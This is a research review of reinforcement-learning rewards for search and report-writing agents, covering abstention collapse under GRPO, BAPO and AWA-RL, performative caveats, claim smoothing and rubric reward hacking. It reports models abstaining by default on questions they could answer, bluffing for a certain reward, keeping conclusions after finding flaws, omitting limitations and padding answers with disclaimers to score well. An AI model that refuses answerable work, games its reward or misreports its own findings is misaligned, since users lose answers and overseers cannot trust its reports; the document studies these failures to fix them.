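Yang and colleagues tested the effect with a penalty of 0.1 on a mix of questions, some with their supporting passages deleted. With standard GRPO, the model was abstaining on 61–79% of the answerable questions within 50 steps. A threshold of 9% gives little reason to abstain that often, since even before training the model answered 17–19% of similar questions correctly with the evidence in place.

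They then dropped the division by the standard deviation. In these runs, raising the penalty from 0 to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 increased abstention on the deleted-evidence questions from 31.3% to 40.6%, 42.2% and 44.9%. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 24.7% to 20.9% over the same range, a modest drop compared with the collapse.

Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, so applying it to their runs is an inference, but several details support it. They standardized the reward within groups of sixteen attempts, where a lone abstention among fifteen wrong answers has an advantage of +3.87. Their instructions told the model that it could return "not enough information", so training could reinforce abstentions from the beginning. Abstention rewards of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 had nearly the same effect, as expected if standardization cancels the size of the reward.

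Other details complicate this explanation. Zhang and colleagues removed training questions that the model had failed on every trial attempt, which should make groups without a correct answer less common. They also describe a separate reward for citing the right passages, with a penalty for irrelevant citations. An abstention with no citations would miss the reward but avoid the penalty. Repeating the run at r = 0.05 without dividing by the standard deviation would test the explanation directly.

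### Why a warm start helps

Zhang and colleagues' agent already answered 53.0% of the benchmark questions correctly after imitating successful trajectories, before any reinforcement learning. At that rate, a group of sixteen attempts almost always contains a correct answer, and a small reward for abstaining falls below the group's mean reward. On the hardest questions, every attempt to answer may still fail, so abstention can become more common there without becoming the dominant response to all questions. This would explain the 23.9% abstention rate at r = 0.2.

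However, the agent also never abstained on the benchmarks after the warm start's imitation stage, so GRPO had fewer abstentions to reinforce at first. The experiments cannot separate the benefit of being right more often from the benefit of starting without a habit of abstaining. A warm start on trajectories that included some justified abstentions would help to distinguish the two.

Experiments outside search show that a higher success rate can by itself help keep a model from settling for a certain reward. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models on logic puzzles in which one verdict earned a small certain reward, even when it was false, while the other earned more, but only if a program accepted the supporting work. This resembles the choice between abstaining and answering, although here the certain reward went to a bluff. With the same payoffs, the original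 model ended up mostly bluffing or undecided in all three runs, while a version first trained only on checked work, which raised its success rate from 66% to 77%, remained mostly honest in all three. Both versions started out giving the honest verdict about 95% of the time, so the difference did not come from an initial habit of bluffing.

Bottman and Oblomkov describe training near the threshold as a race. The model makes fewer attempts because they rarely succeed, but it gets better with practice at those it still makes. It recovers only if it improves fast enough, before the attempts stop. To test this, they ran a control that rewarded attempts at random, at the model's original success rate, so improving did not increase the reward. Below the threshold, all nine of these runs collapsed, while five of the nine matching runs with a real checker avoided collapse.

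Bottman and Oblomkov also tested abstention directly, on grade-school mathematics. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. It kept answering in the one run where the penalty set the answering threshold at about 75%, but collapsed into abstention in both runs with a threshold of about 90%. These runs did not divide by the standard deviation, and the collapse came roughly where the answering threshold predicts. The result at 75% fits the idea of a race, although they did not run the random-payment control for abstention.

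For search agents, this suggests training a model to search effectively before rewarding it for abstaining. This initial training doesn't guarantee that the model will keep answering, because a model can start abstaining even on questions it can answer reliably.

### How hard questions can silence easy ones

Che and colleagues demonstrated this without using search or dividing by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions on which answering everything lost points on average. The ideal policy was to answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones. In all three runs, the median probability that the model would answer an easy question fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer these questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

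The hard questions caused the collapse. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from those questions and changed nothing else in training, the model kept answering the easy ones. The same parameters control abstention on every question, so each push toward abstaining on a hard question also affected the easy ones. Their proof requires this sharing. If each question had its own parameters, training would approach the answering threshold.

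Developers often add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting too far from the original, and might expect it to prevent the model from giving up. Che and colleagues show that the penalty's effect weakens as the model stops answering, at the same rate as the reward's effect. Once the model almost never answers, neither has much effect. In a single run, a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed by step 10 and did not recover until between steps 6,300 and 7,900. Zhang and colleagues had removed the KL penalty from their training, but this analysis suggests that keeping it would not have prevented a collapse.

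The average reward can hide the problem because, with a penalty for wrong answers, it starts below zero and rises toward zero as the agent abstains more often. Developers therefore need to track both the reward and how often the agent answers questions it can solve.

To fix this, Che and colleagues train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and they apply the threshold only when the model is in use. On the same mixture of questions, this raised the share that the 1.5B model would answer from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. They tested short factual questions, where the model rates its confidence in an answer it can already give. A search agent would also need to estimate what another search might find.

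## Tying the abstention reward to what the model can solve

A fixed abstention reward is the same for a question the model usually gets right and one it never solves. Liu et al. and Zhang et al. have each trained search agents with a reward that depends on the question. Liu et al.'s method, BAPO, rewards abstention only if every attempt in the current GRPO group has failed. Zhang et al.'s method, AWA-RL, bases the reward on the model's success rate on that question, measured before abstention training begins.

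### BAPO: paying only when the whole group fails

BAPO starts from an F1 reward for correctness, with −1 for output that breaks the required format. It adds 0.5 to each abstention, but only in groups where no attempt scores above zero. In a group of eight with one abstention and seven answers that score zero, the abstention gets 0.5. If one of the seven is right, or is wrong but partly overlaps with the reference, the abstention gets nothing.

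Liu and colleagues first tried this rule alone, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 5,000 multi-step questions. The model exploited the rule, abstaining by default instead of working on hard problems. Its accuracy improved less than it did without the abstention reward.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on models that answer factual questions without searching. It found that, early in training, groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominated those that can change how often a model abstains. In such a group, GRPO favours abstaining however small the reward for it, and BAPO's rule leaves that reward in place. Gao and colleagues use a similar rule, which gives +1 for abstaining when the whole group fails and −1 when any attempt succeeds. After training on this rule from the start, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained on 50.0% of test questions, and the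 share it answered correctly fell from 38.7% before training to 36.0%.

BAPO therefore suspends the abstention reward early in training, so that the agent first learns to search and answer. During this period, it restores the reward only when abstentions fall below 5% of outputs. It applies the reward in full once validation accuracy stops improving, for example for five steps in a row.

From then on, BAPO resamples any group that contains neither a correct answer nor an abstention, up to two more times. This makes a question the model can solve less likely to look unsolvable by chance. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail drops from 43% with eight attempts to 8% with 24. BAPO also withholds the abstention reward when a group of eight contains four or more different answers, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model is still exploring.

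The table shows the effect of these controls on the 3B model, averaged over four benchmarks. Precision is the share of correct answers among the questions the agent answered.

| Training reward | Correct | Abstained | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 45.1% | 0% | 45.1% |
| 0.5 for every abstention | 30.6% | 53.1% | 62.4% |
| 0.5 in failed groups only | 37.8% | 35.2% | 56.0% |
| The same, with the early suspension | 43.3% | 20.4% | 52.0% |
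| Full BAPO, with the diversity rule | 44.8% | 16.8% | 52.8% |

Restricting the reward to failed groups prevented about half of the accuracy loss, and delaying it prevented most of the rest. The diversity rule contributed little. Its rationale is also debatable, because eight different wrong answers from eight attempts may well be guesses, in which case abstaining would be better.

The 5% floor matters more, because without it the model stopped abstaining during the early phase and never resumed. Gao and colleagues saw the same when they rewarded only correctness in their first training stage, which left no abstentions to reinforce later. But raising the floor to 20% produced 30.2% abstention and reduced accuracy to 39.2%.

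On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, BAPO averaged 50.5% accuracy and 57.8% precision, while training for correctness alone gave 51.7% for both. On the 14B model, BAPO lowered accuracy from 56.6% to 54.0% and raised precision from 56.6% to 65.7%. The four test sets together contain only 725 questions, so the 1.2-point loss of accuracy on the 7B model is too small to distinguish from noise. The gain in precision is consistent across model sizes.

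Liu and colleagues also used the failed-group rule to select examples for the 7B model to imitate, keeping an abstention whenever none of eight attempts was correct. Accuracy averaged only 21.7%. BAPO identifies hard questions with nearly the same rule, so a good deal of its advantage must come from how and when it applies the reward.

### AWA-RL: a reward set by past success

Zhang and colleagues first run a version of the model that has not been trained to abstain on every training question, and record its success rate p. They treat any rate below 0.05 as 0.05. The basic reward for abstaining is then

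1 − p^γ

where γ, the "courage" exponent, lies between 0 and 1. A lower exponent makes abstaining less attractive, which is meant to offset the model's bias toward "lazy refusal".

A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so answering a question with a prior success rate of 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.3.

| Exponent | p^γ | Reward for abstaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
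| 1 | 0.3 | 0.70 | Abstain |
| 0.2 | 0.786 | 0.21 | Answer |

Abstaining and answering earn the same reward at a success rate of 50% when the exponent is 1, and at about 25% when it is 0.2. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the abstention reward with p^γ, which would make answering the better choice at any success rate above about 3%. But the exponent changes only the reward, and the agent's chance of being right is still 0.3.

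AWA-RL then corrects the reward according to how often the model abstains across the whole batch of training questions. Let m be the expected abstention rate, which is the average of 1 − p^γ over the batch, and a the actual rate. If a is above m, the reward becomes

(1 − p^γ) − (a − m)/(1 − m) × (2 − p^γ)

The reward falls to −1 if every attempt in the batch abstains. If a is below m, a similar formula raises it, up to +1 if no attempt abstains.

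Suppose every question in the batch has a success rate of 0.3, and the model abstains 40% of the time. With an exponent of 0.2, the expected abstention rate is 21%, so the model is abstaining too much, and the reward for abstaining drops from 0.21 to about −0.07, which is less than a wrong answer earns. With an exponent of 1, the expected rate is 70%, and the reward rises from 0.70 to about 0.83. In practice, Zhang and colleagues smooth and round the correction so that the reward does not jump at every step.

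The best setting was an exponent of 0.2 after a warm start. Averaged over three benchmarks, it gave 52.9% accuracy, 66.2% precision and a 19.2% abstention rate, against 55.2%, 55.9% and 1.2% without an abstention reward. If the two agents were otherwise alike, about 13% of the additional abstentions replaced a correct answer, compared with 28% under the fixed reward of 0.2.

Part of that difference arises because the fixed reward produced more abstention. With an exponent of 0.25, AWA-RL abstained at a similar rate, 22.5% against 23.9% for the fixed reward. It answered 50.9% of questions correctly, against 48.8%, and gave slightly fewer wrong answers. After a warm start, AWA-RL's advantage is therefore about two points of accuracy. The advantage is much larger without a warm start, because fixed rewards then led the model to abstain on nearly every question, while AWA-RL with an exponent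 of 0.2 reached 45.9% accuracy and abstained on 24.6% of questions.

Zhang and colleagues did not test the two parts of the reward separately. The batch correction might prevent a collapse by itself, since it removes the advantage of abstaining once abstentions become too common. Training with the correction and a fixed abstention reward would show how much tying the reward to success rates adds.

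There are two reasons to doubt that they add much. First, at the best setting, the agent abstained on 34.1% of questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 13.7% of those from MuSiQue, even though MuSiQue was much harder for it. If the agent had learned to abstain where it was likely to fail, we would expect the opposite. But the corpus may lack more of the evidence for 2WikiMultiHopQA, or gaps may be easier to notice there. Second, Wei and colleagues tried giving a reward of +1 for abstaining on questions that the model appeared unable to answer, and found that their simple three-level reward generally worked better than this and other more complicated variants.

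### What the two summary scores penalize

Both papers combine accuracy and precision into one score. Liu and colleagues use a reliability score from earlier work, where ρ is the abstention rate:

reliability = (1 − ρ) × precision + ρ × accuracy

This simplifies to accuracy × (1 + ρ). Zhang and colleagues introduce RA-F1, the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy:

RA-F1 = 2 × precision × accuracy / (precision + accuracy)

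RA-F1 is the number of correct answers divided by the sum of correct answers, wrong answers and half the abstentions, so an abstention adds half as much to the denominator as a wrong answer. Consider an agent that can answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, and three ways it might abstain on 20 of them.

| Which 20 it abstains on | Correct | Wrong | Reliability | RA-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (it answers everything) | 50 | 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
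| Questions it would get wrong | 50 | 30 | 60.0 | 55.6 |
| A random selection | 40 | 40 | 48.0 | 44.4 |
| Questions it would get right | 30 | 50 | 36.0 | 33.3 |

Both scores reward well-chosen abstentions and penalize badly chosen ones, but reliability barely penalizes random abstention. A model that gives ten fewer correct answers and ten fewer wrong ones loses only two points. Liu and colleagues describe reliability as penalizing excessive "lazy" abstention. Yet the 3B model trained on the failed-group rule alone, training they describe as reward hacking, scored 49.0, while the model trained for correctness scored 45.1.

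RA-F1 is stricter, but it can also hide a large loss of accuracy. With an exponent of 1 after a warm start, AWA-RL's accuracy was 45.8%, more than nine points lower than without an abstention reward, yet its RA-F1 was slightly higher, at 56.1 against 55.6. Readers therefore also need the counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, although these don't show whether the agent searched before it abstained.

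### The missing question: did this attempt search?

The rewards have the same limitation, because both depend on how often the model solves a question and not directly on how hard the agent searched in the attempt being scored.

Early quitting can also distort BAPO's measure of difficulty. If seven of eight attempts quit after one query and the eighth searches properly but gets the answer wrong, no attempt is correct. BAPO therefore treats the question as beyond the model's ability and gives each of the seven abstentions a reward of 0.5. Each abstention then has an advantage of +0.38, while the attempt that searched properly has −2.65. If all eight quit, BAPO again treats the question as too hard, but the rewards are equal, so training neither reinforces nor corrects early quitting.

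BAPO's early phase reduces this risk because the agent has learned to search by the time abstaining earns the full reward, but a later decline is still possible. In a run with the 14B model, the abstention rate fell from 20% to 5% during the first 60 steps, then climbed above 25% after the full reward began. The other two controls do not help in this example. Resampling applies only to groups without an abstention, and a group of seven identical abstentions and one wrong answer counts as low diversity, so the reward stays on.

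One possible fix is to calculate the success rate only over attempts that gave an answer. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this, then raises the advantage of abstaining if the rate is below one half and lowers it if the rate is above one half. If every attempt in a group abstains, there is no success rate to calculate, so the method makes no adjustment. But in the example where seven attempts quit early, the only answer was wrong, so the success rate is zero and the adjustment would raise the advantage of each abstention from +0.38 to +1.38. The method needs a reasonable number of real attempts to work, and Pan and colleagues did not test it on search agents.

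AWA-RL answers this part of the objection better. It measures success before abstention training, so an agent that later quits early cannot make a question look harder than it was. If quitting becomes widespread, the batch correction removes the gain in reward. However, the correction controls only how often the model abstains, so an agent can abstain at the expected rate and still give up after a single query each time it does.

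A low prior success rate may also reflect poor searching. If the original model failed because it wrote bad queries, AWA-RL gives a larger reward for abstaining on the questions where the model most needs to learn to search better. Its citation reward discourages quitting early, since an agent that quits immediately has nothing useful to cite. This is the closest either design comes to rewarding effort, but it rewards only the evidence found, so when no evidence exists, a thorough search may earn no more than a careless one.

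Neither paper reports how many searches its agents made before abstaining, which would be the most direct test. Liu and colleagues checked whether the model trained only for correctness failed all five attempts at the questions on which BAPO abstained. It did so on 74.7% of them at the 3B size and 76.7% at the 7B and 14B sizes, so it solved about a quarter at least once. Abstaining on that quarter may not have been premature, because one success in five attempts may be luck and falls short of the one-half threshold. A better searcher might also have solved some of the remaining three-quarters, so abstaining on those was not necessarily justified.

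Liu and colleagues illustrate BAPO with a question about where the director of the film "Winds of the Pampas" was born. The BAPO-trained agent searched for the film once, found only films with similar titles, and abstained with two of its three searches left. The model trained for correctness used all three, never found the film, and wrongly answered "Shanghai, China". Abstaining was clearly the better output, and the evidence may not have been in the corpus. But one failed search was a weak reason to give up, and BAPO's reward for abstaining would have been the same after three searches.

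Zhang and colleagues present a more careful abstention, in which the agent searched at length but still missed a sensible next step. The question required finding the total length of Nanjing's highways in miles. After six searches, the agent had found the relevant passage, but the number was missing from the corpus's copy. The passage did give the highway density, 3.38 kilometres per 100 square kilometres. Nanjing covers roughly 6,600 square kilometres, which implies about 139 miles, and the reference answer is 140. The agent never looked up the area, although that figure may also have been missing from the corpus.

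Yang and colleagues reward progress more directly. They add a bonus for retrieving the passage that states the answer and a smaller one for retrieving the articles that lead to it. Both bonuses depend only on what the agent retrieved, so they do not change whether answering or abstaining earns more reward at the end. If the passage is missing, an agent that retrieves the articles leading to it can still earn the smaller bonus, while one that quits at the start earns neither. This method requires knowing in advance which articles lead to the answer, as the designers of training questions often do. When nobody knows, the remaining option is to check the trajectory itself before rewarding the abstention.

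## What makes a caveat performative

When its search leaves a gap, an agent that writes long reports can still write the report and add a caveat or a list of open questions instead of abstaining outright. A caveat should help readers judge how far to trust a claim, but a performative one can earn credit from a grader without doing that, either because it doesn't reflect what the search found or because the report makes the same claims it would have made without the caveat.

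Readers rarely see how a grader scored a report, so in practice they can judge only whether a caveat is useful. As with premature abstention, calling a useless caveat a reward hack also requires evidence about training.

### Five tests for a caveat

A reader can ask five questions about any caveat:

1. Is it specific to this question? It should concern a particular source, measurement, place or period.
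2. Is it true of what the search found? The fragrance report's warning that sources may differ on the release date fails here, because no result disagreed.
3. Does it name what would resolve it, such as a document, a study or a measurement?
4. Does it change the strength of any claim? Some claim should be narrower or less certain than it would be without the caveat.
5. Would it read the same in a report on another subject? Swapping in a different topic shows whether the sentence still works.

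The first and last questions overlap, but a caveat can mention its subject and still be generic. "Sources on Curious may differ" would work for any product with the name changed. On the third question, *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (2025) sets a similar standard for research papers. The limitations they state should point to concrete steps that would improve the work. If a gap is permanent, for instance because a fire destroyed the only copy of a record, the agent should say so in the caveat.

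Suppose an agent has to report on whether later school start times improve teenagers' exam results. It finds three studies, and its report might contain any of these caveats:

- **A.** "All three studies compare the same schools before and after the change. A comparison with schools that kept the old start time would show whether something else caused the gain." The summary accordingly says that later starts may improve results.
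- **B.** "Findings may not apply in every context, and further research is needed."
- **C.** "The largest study measured grades that teachers awarded, not exam results. The district's exam records would show whether those improved too." The summary nevertheless says that the largest study found better exam results.

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to this question? | Yes | No | Yes |
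| True of what the search found? | Yes | Too vague to check | Yes |
| Names what would resolve it? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Changes the strength of a claim? | Yes | No | No |
| Would read the same elsewhere? | No | Yes | No |

Caveat A is useful and B is performative. C is accurate and would help anyone who read it, but the summary misinforms readers who stop there. C would become useful if the summary referred to teachers' grades, and A would stop being useful if the summary dropped the word "may". The fourth test therefore requires reading the caveat alongside the report's conclusions.

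Failing the fifth test suggests that a caveat is performative but doesn't prove it. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) analysed the Limitations sections of 16,067 papers on language technology, most of them from after the main conferences made the section mandatory in late 2022. It compared 29 research areas on 40 types of limitation, and about 97% of the area-limitation pairs did not differ significantly from the field average. This similarity may partly reflect ritual, but the types are broad, and many papers do share a limitation, such as having tested only a few models.

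A caveat can also be true and still tell the reader nothing new. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rewrite 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, and counted the qualifications that had no support in the text the models received. Two PhD students then checked 60 of these against the full papers. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. The redundant ones often qualified text that was already cautious. The warranted ones resemble lucky abstentions, because they turned out to be right although the model had no evidence for them.

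One model, GPT-6-astra, also withdrew some of the original claims, and the students judged these changes more favorably. Of the 18 retractions that both students identified, they agreed that 13 were warranted and one was unnecessary. The samples are small, but they suggest that changing a claim is more likely to be worthwhile than adding a qualification to it. Redundant qualifications also made the text harder to read. Four readers rated GPT-6-astra's heavily qualified rewrites 5.05 out of 7 for ease of reading, compared with 5.75 for versions it had only polished, though they answered every comprehension question correctly for both.

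### Open questions that another query would answer

A list of unresolved questions needs the same tests, but the second one is harder to apply. The search may have left a question unanswered only because the agent never tried to answer it. For example, the report on school start times might end with four open questions even though the agent stopped with five search calls left.

| Question listed as unresolved | What the trajectory shows | Assessment |
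|---|---|---|
| Would the gain hold up against schools that kept the old start time? | Several differently worded searches found no such study, and a recent review says that none exists | Genuine gap |
| Did the gain last longer than a year? | One search result mentioned a three-year follow-up, which the agent never opened | Abandoned search |
| When did the largest district change its start time? | The agent never searched for the date | Abandoned search |
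| What does this mean for the future of education? | No search could settle it | Ritual |

A gap is genuine when the sources the agent can reach do not contain the evidence. The two abandoned searches are small premature abstentions, but in the report their caveats look as good as the one about the genuine gap. Both are specific, make it obvious what would resolve them, and would not fit a report on another subject. A reader can tell the difference only by checking the trajectory or running the missing query.

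*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu et al., 2026) describes an agent that was estimating the greenhouse gas emissions from producing argan oil. The agent reported that data on the energy used to extract the oil were not readily available, substituted figures for rapeseed and coconut, and disclosed the substitution as a limitation. Its log contains no search of the standard databases for this kind of analysis. Those databases may not cover argan oil, so this may not have been a premature abstention, but the agent had little basis for saying the data were unavailable.

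Open questions can also disguise a limitation. Thaeprasit and colleagues found 90 papers from 2025 whose Limitations sections contained no direct statement of a limitation. Some described extending the work as a topic for future exploration without saying that the results covered only the cases tested. A search agent can do the same by asking whether a finding holds in other countries instead of stating that all its sources come from one country.

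### Finding a flaw and keeping the conclusion

Caveats that leave the conclusion unchanged, like C in the example, appear to be common. Fei and colleagues document many in AutoResearchEval, a collection of 800 trajectories. Eight agents, each a different model running in one of three software frameworks, attempted the same 100 research tasks derived from published papers. The task descriptions left out the papers' findings, but some agents found the original paper while searching. The agents had to plan a study, search the literature, run code, analyse the results, write a report and review it. Most search agents do less than this, but the final report raises the same problem as a search agent's answer.

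Experts read complete trajectories and grouped the failures they found into 45 patterns. A judge based on Claude Opus 5 then examined all 800 runs. It could open each run's logs, code, data and report, and repeat calculations, so it could detect when a report contradicted the agent's own files. On 50 trajectories that experts had also labelled, the experts agreed with 85.4% of the patterns the judge flagged, and the judge found 80.7% of the patterns the experts had flagged.

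In 660 of the 800 analyses (82.5%), the agent found a critical flaw while reviewing its work and then reported its conclusion unchanged. This was the most frequent pattern. In 62.2%, the report omitted a critical limitation.

One agent compared ways to forecast the load on heating and cooling systems. Its abstract opened with the claim that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. But the network had performed barely better than guessing the same value every time, and the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in its own review. It could easily have retrained the network or rewritten the abstract, but it did neither. The caveat was specific, true and easy to resolve, so only the fourth test catches the problem.

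Another report listed five limitations but left out the two that invalidated its result. The agent had modelled which obstacles most discourage small and medium-sized businesses from adopting technology, and concluded that a lack of skills came first. The report omitted that this ranking followed directly from weights the agent had chosen itself. Its robustness test only varied those weights by up to 40%, so it could not show whether they were realistic. The report also omitted that the study answered a different question from the one behind the task, which concerned the accuracy of a prediction. This second omission is harder to blame on the agent, which may not have known what measure the paper used because the task description did not include the published result.

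The five tests would have missed both omissions because they apply only to caveats that a report contains. A reader also has to ask what could make the main conclusion wrong and check whether the report mentions it. Counting the limitations doesn't help, since this report listed many.

The headline percentages are probably too high. Fei and colleagues told the judge to describe 25 to 40 problems per trajectory. An automatic check normally rejected any analysis with fewer than 28 problems in total or fewer than three about the agent's self-review, and the judge then had to find at least five more. These quotas encourage the judge to report doubtful problems, and the experts who validated its work used the same rubric. Comparisons between similar patterns are more reliable. In 660 runs, agents found a flaw but kept their conclusion, and in 502 they missed a fatal flaw, which suggests that agents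 have at least as much trouble acting on flaws as noticing them.

These results show that the behaviour occurs, but not that rewarding caveats in training caused it. Fei and colleagues tested existing models and did not compare versions trained with and without such a reward. The agents never saw the judge's rubric, and the judge found only one case, a borderline one, of an agent exploiting a reviewer's scoring. A simpler explanation is that the set-up required every agent to criticize its own report but not to revise it afterwards. Time and token limits may also have discouraged revisions.

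In the experiments by Liao and colleagues, the number of unsupported qualifications also depended heavily on the request. GPT-6-astra added almost none when asked to polish a paragraph, many when asked for scientific accuracy, and even more when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Training may have caused this pattern, but Liao and colleagues could not determine which part of training was responsible.

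### Reports that hedge too little

Many reports have the opposite problem. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses "smoothing" for conclusions that draw on several sources and have some support, but are stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. For example, one report said that a technique for training models across hospitals "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences in the hospitals' data, but according to the sources it only reduces the problem.

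To measure smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues first extract a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one model searches the full text of every cited document for supporting evidence, and another looks for evidence that contradicts or limits it. The method groups the findings by topic, so that evidence on the same point appears together. A judge model then scores the conclusion according to the smallest repair that would make it faithful to the evidence:

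| Score | Repair needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change an important part of the claim, such as its scope or certainty |
| 4 | Substantially narrow or rebalance the conclusion |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

They applied this to seven systems and 125 questions from four benchmarks. On every benchmark, at least 22% of each system's conclusions scored 3 or higher. For Google's Gemini Deep Research, 85% to 93% did. Two of the researchers also scored 73 of the claims. They broadly agreed with the judge, but were more lenient towards some of the claims it flagged. The judge's score was within one point of the first researcher's on 93% of the claims, but that researcher gave a 3 or higher to only 62% of the claims that the judge had scored that way. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, although the judge and the first researcher ranked the three systems in this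 sample in the same order.

Part of the problem is that agents cite documents they have barely read. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited and relied on search excerpts for the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, although its search tool may have shown it more text than the researchers could see. An agent that has read only an excerpt can easily miss a condition stated later in the document, but it can still add a generic caveat without reading the document.

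Singha Roy and colleagues tested two remedies on 61 questions from this benchmark. One was to give the agent the full text of the documents its first report had cited, with web search turned off. The other was to add calibration instructions to state the conditions under which a result held, report disagreements between sources, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion than the sources supported, and use conclusive language only where the evidence clearly justified it. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or higher.

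| Agent | Web search only | Search and instructions | Full documents | Documents and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 26% | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61% | 44% | 51% | 25% |

The two remedies together more than halved the share for both agents, but neither did much for Luna by itself. A likely reason is that an agent needs the details of its sources to know which qualifications apply.

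Some of the improved conclusions did not hedge more. In a report on how AI systems can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, one agent first wrote that protection for older knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". When given the documents and instructions, it listed both frozen and soft protection as options, and the score improved from 4 to 1. Other conclusions improved mainly because they added a disclaimer. A report on medical data kept its recommended combination of safeguards but added that the documents did not show that it would eliminate the technical or legal barriers, and the score improved from 3 to 1. Liao and colleagues would probably count a sentence like this as defensive if the source material did not support it, so readers cannot tell from a caveat's form alone whether it is useful.

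This is a problem for any remedy that penalizes hedging by counting it. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) uses a mild penalty of this kind to train image-captioning models. Each caption is allowed a number of uncertain phrases that depends on its length, and each extra phrase multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra phrases reduce it by 39%. The allowance protects occasional uncertainty, but the penalty treats necessary and empty hedges alike. Applied to research reports, it would reward an agent as much for deleting caveat A from the school report as for deleting B, and deleting A would make smoothing worse.

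Rewarding only a low smoothing score could encourage an agent to qualify everything, because the judge checks for conclusions that are too strong but does not penalize redundant caveats. A reward would need to penalize both unsupported confidence and caveats that do not reflect the evidence.

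## How rubrics and judges come to pay for caveats and open questions

A criterion such as "states limitations" can encourage performative caveats if the judge marks it as met whenever a report contains a sentence about limitations.

### A rubric with two caveat criteria

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. Eight concern content, such as naming the largest study on the question or giving its main result. The other two are "states limitations" and "lists open questions". Under the usual weighted average, each criterion is worth 0.1. A thorough report that meets six content criteria but has no caveats or open questions scores 0.6. A shallow report that meets only four content criteria but ends with generic paragraphs on limitations and open questions also scores 0.6.

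Now suppose the judge credits a caveat only if the search record confirms the gap that the caveat describes.

| Report | Any caveat earns credit | Only confirmed gaps earn credit |
|---|---|---|
| Six content criteria, no caveats | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Four content criteria, two generic caveats | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Six content criteria, two generic caveats | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Six content criteria, two caveats about genuine gaps | 0.8 | 0.8 |

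The check breaks the tie between the thorough report and the shallow one. It also separates the last two reports, which differ only in whether their caveats are useful. No report can get the last 0.2 on a question with no genuine gaps, but this does little harm under GRPO, which compares only attempts at the same question.

Without the check, adding caveats is the easiest way to raise the score. The two generic paragraphs need no search and add 0.2 almost every time, while meeting another content criterion may take several searches, which may fail. If eight attempts all meet the same six content criteria and only one adds the paragraphs, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each.

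Giving the caveat criteria less weight solves only part of the problem. With weights of 1.0 for content and 0.3 for caveats, the thorough report scores 0.70 and the shallow one 0.53. But in the group of eight, where the attempts differ only in their caveats, the advantages stay the same. The lower weight shrinks the differences between rewards, but GRPO divides those differences by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor.

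Once every attempt includes the paragraphs, the two criteria stop affecting the advantages, so training neither reinforces the habit nor removes it. The agent can still score higher by finding more content, so in this example we should expect reports with stock caveats, but not necessarily less searching.

The experiments below test parts of the mechanism, mostly on models that answer medical, scientific or legal questions without searching. None of them is a direct test, which would train a search agent with and without the caveat criteria and count the performative caveats in each case.

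### Why rubrics favour adding text

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, including disclaimers and formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the judge to verify a claim, or that penalize unwanted content, carried 8.6%. In the physician-written rubrics of HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the shares were closer, at 76.1% and 22.5%. A likely reason is that a designer can easily list what a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer can mislead.

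In line with the weights, responses after training met 42.5% of the criteria that reward presence, up from 27.6%, while the rate for the other kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues then asked three frontier models to compare a trained medical model with the original. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

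Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that a model can meet safety criteria by adding boilerplate disclaimers. They did not measure how often this happened, and their evidence linking the rubrics' structure to the decline in quality is correlational.

### When easy criteria make up for a missed one

The shallow report in the example compensated for missing content with caveats. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* studies this kind of compensation in the most detail, using models that give medical advice. It measures coverage, scored on detailed criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness, scored on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

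Training raised Qwen3-4B's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both criteria the physicians had set for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in the text.

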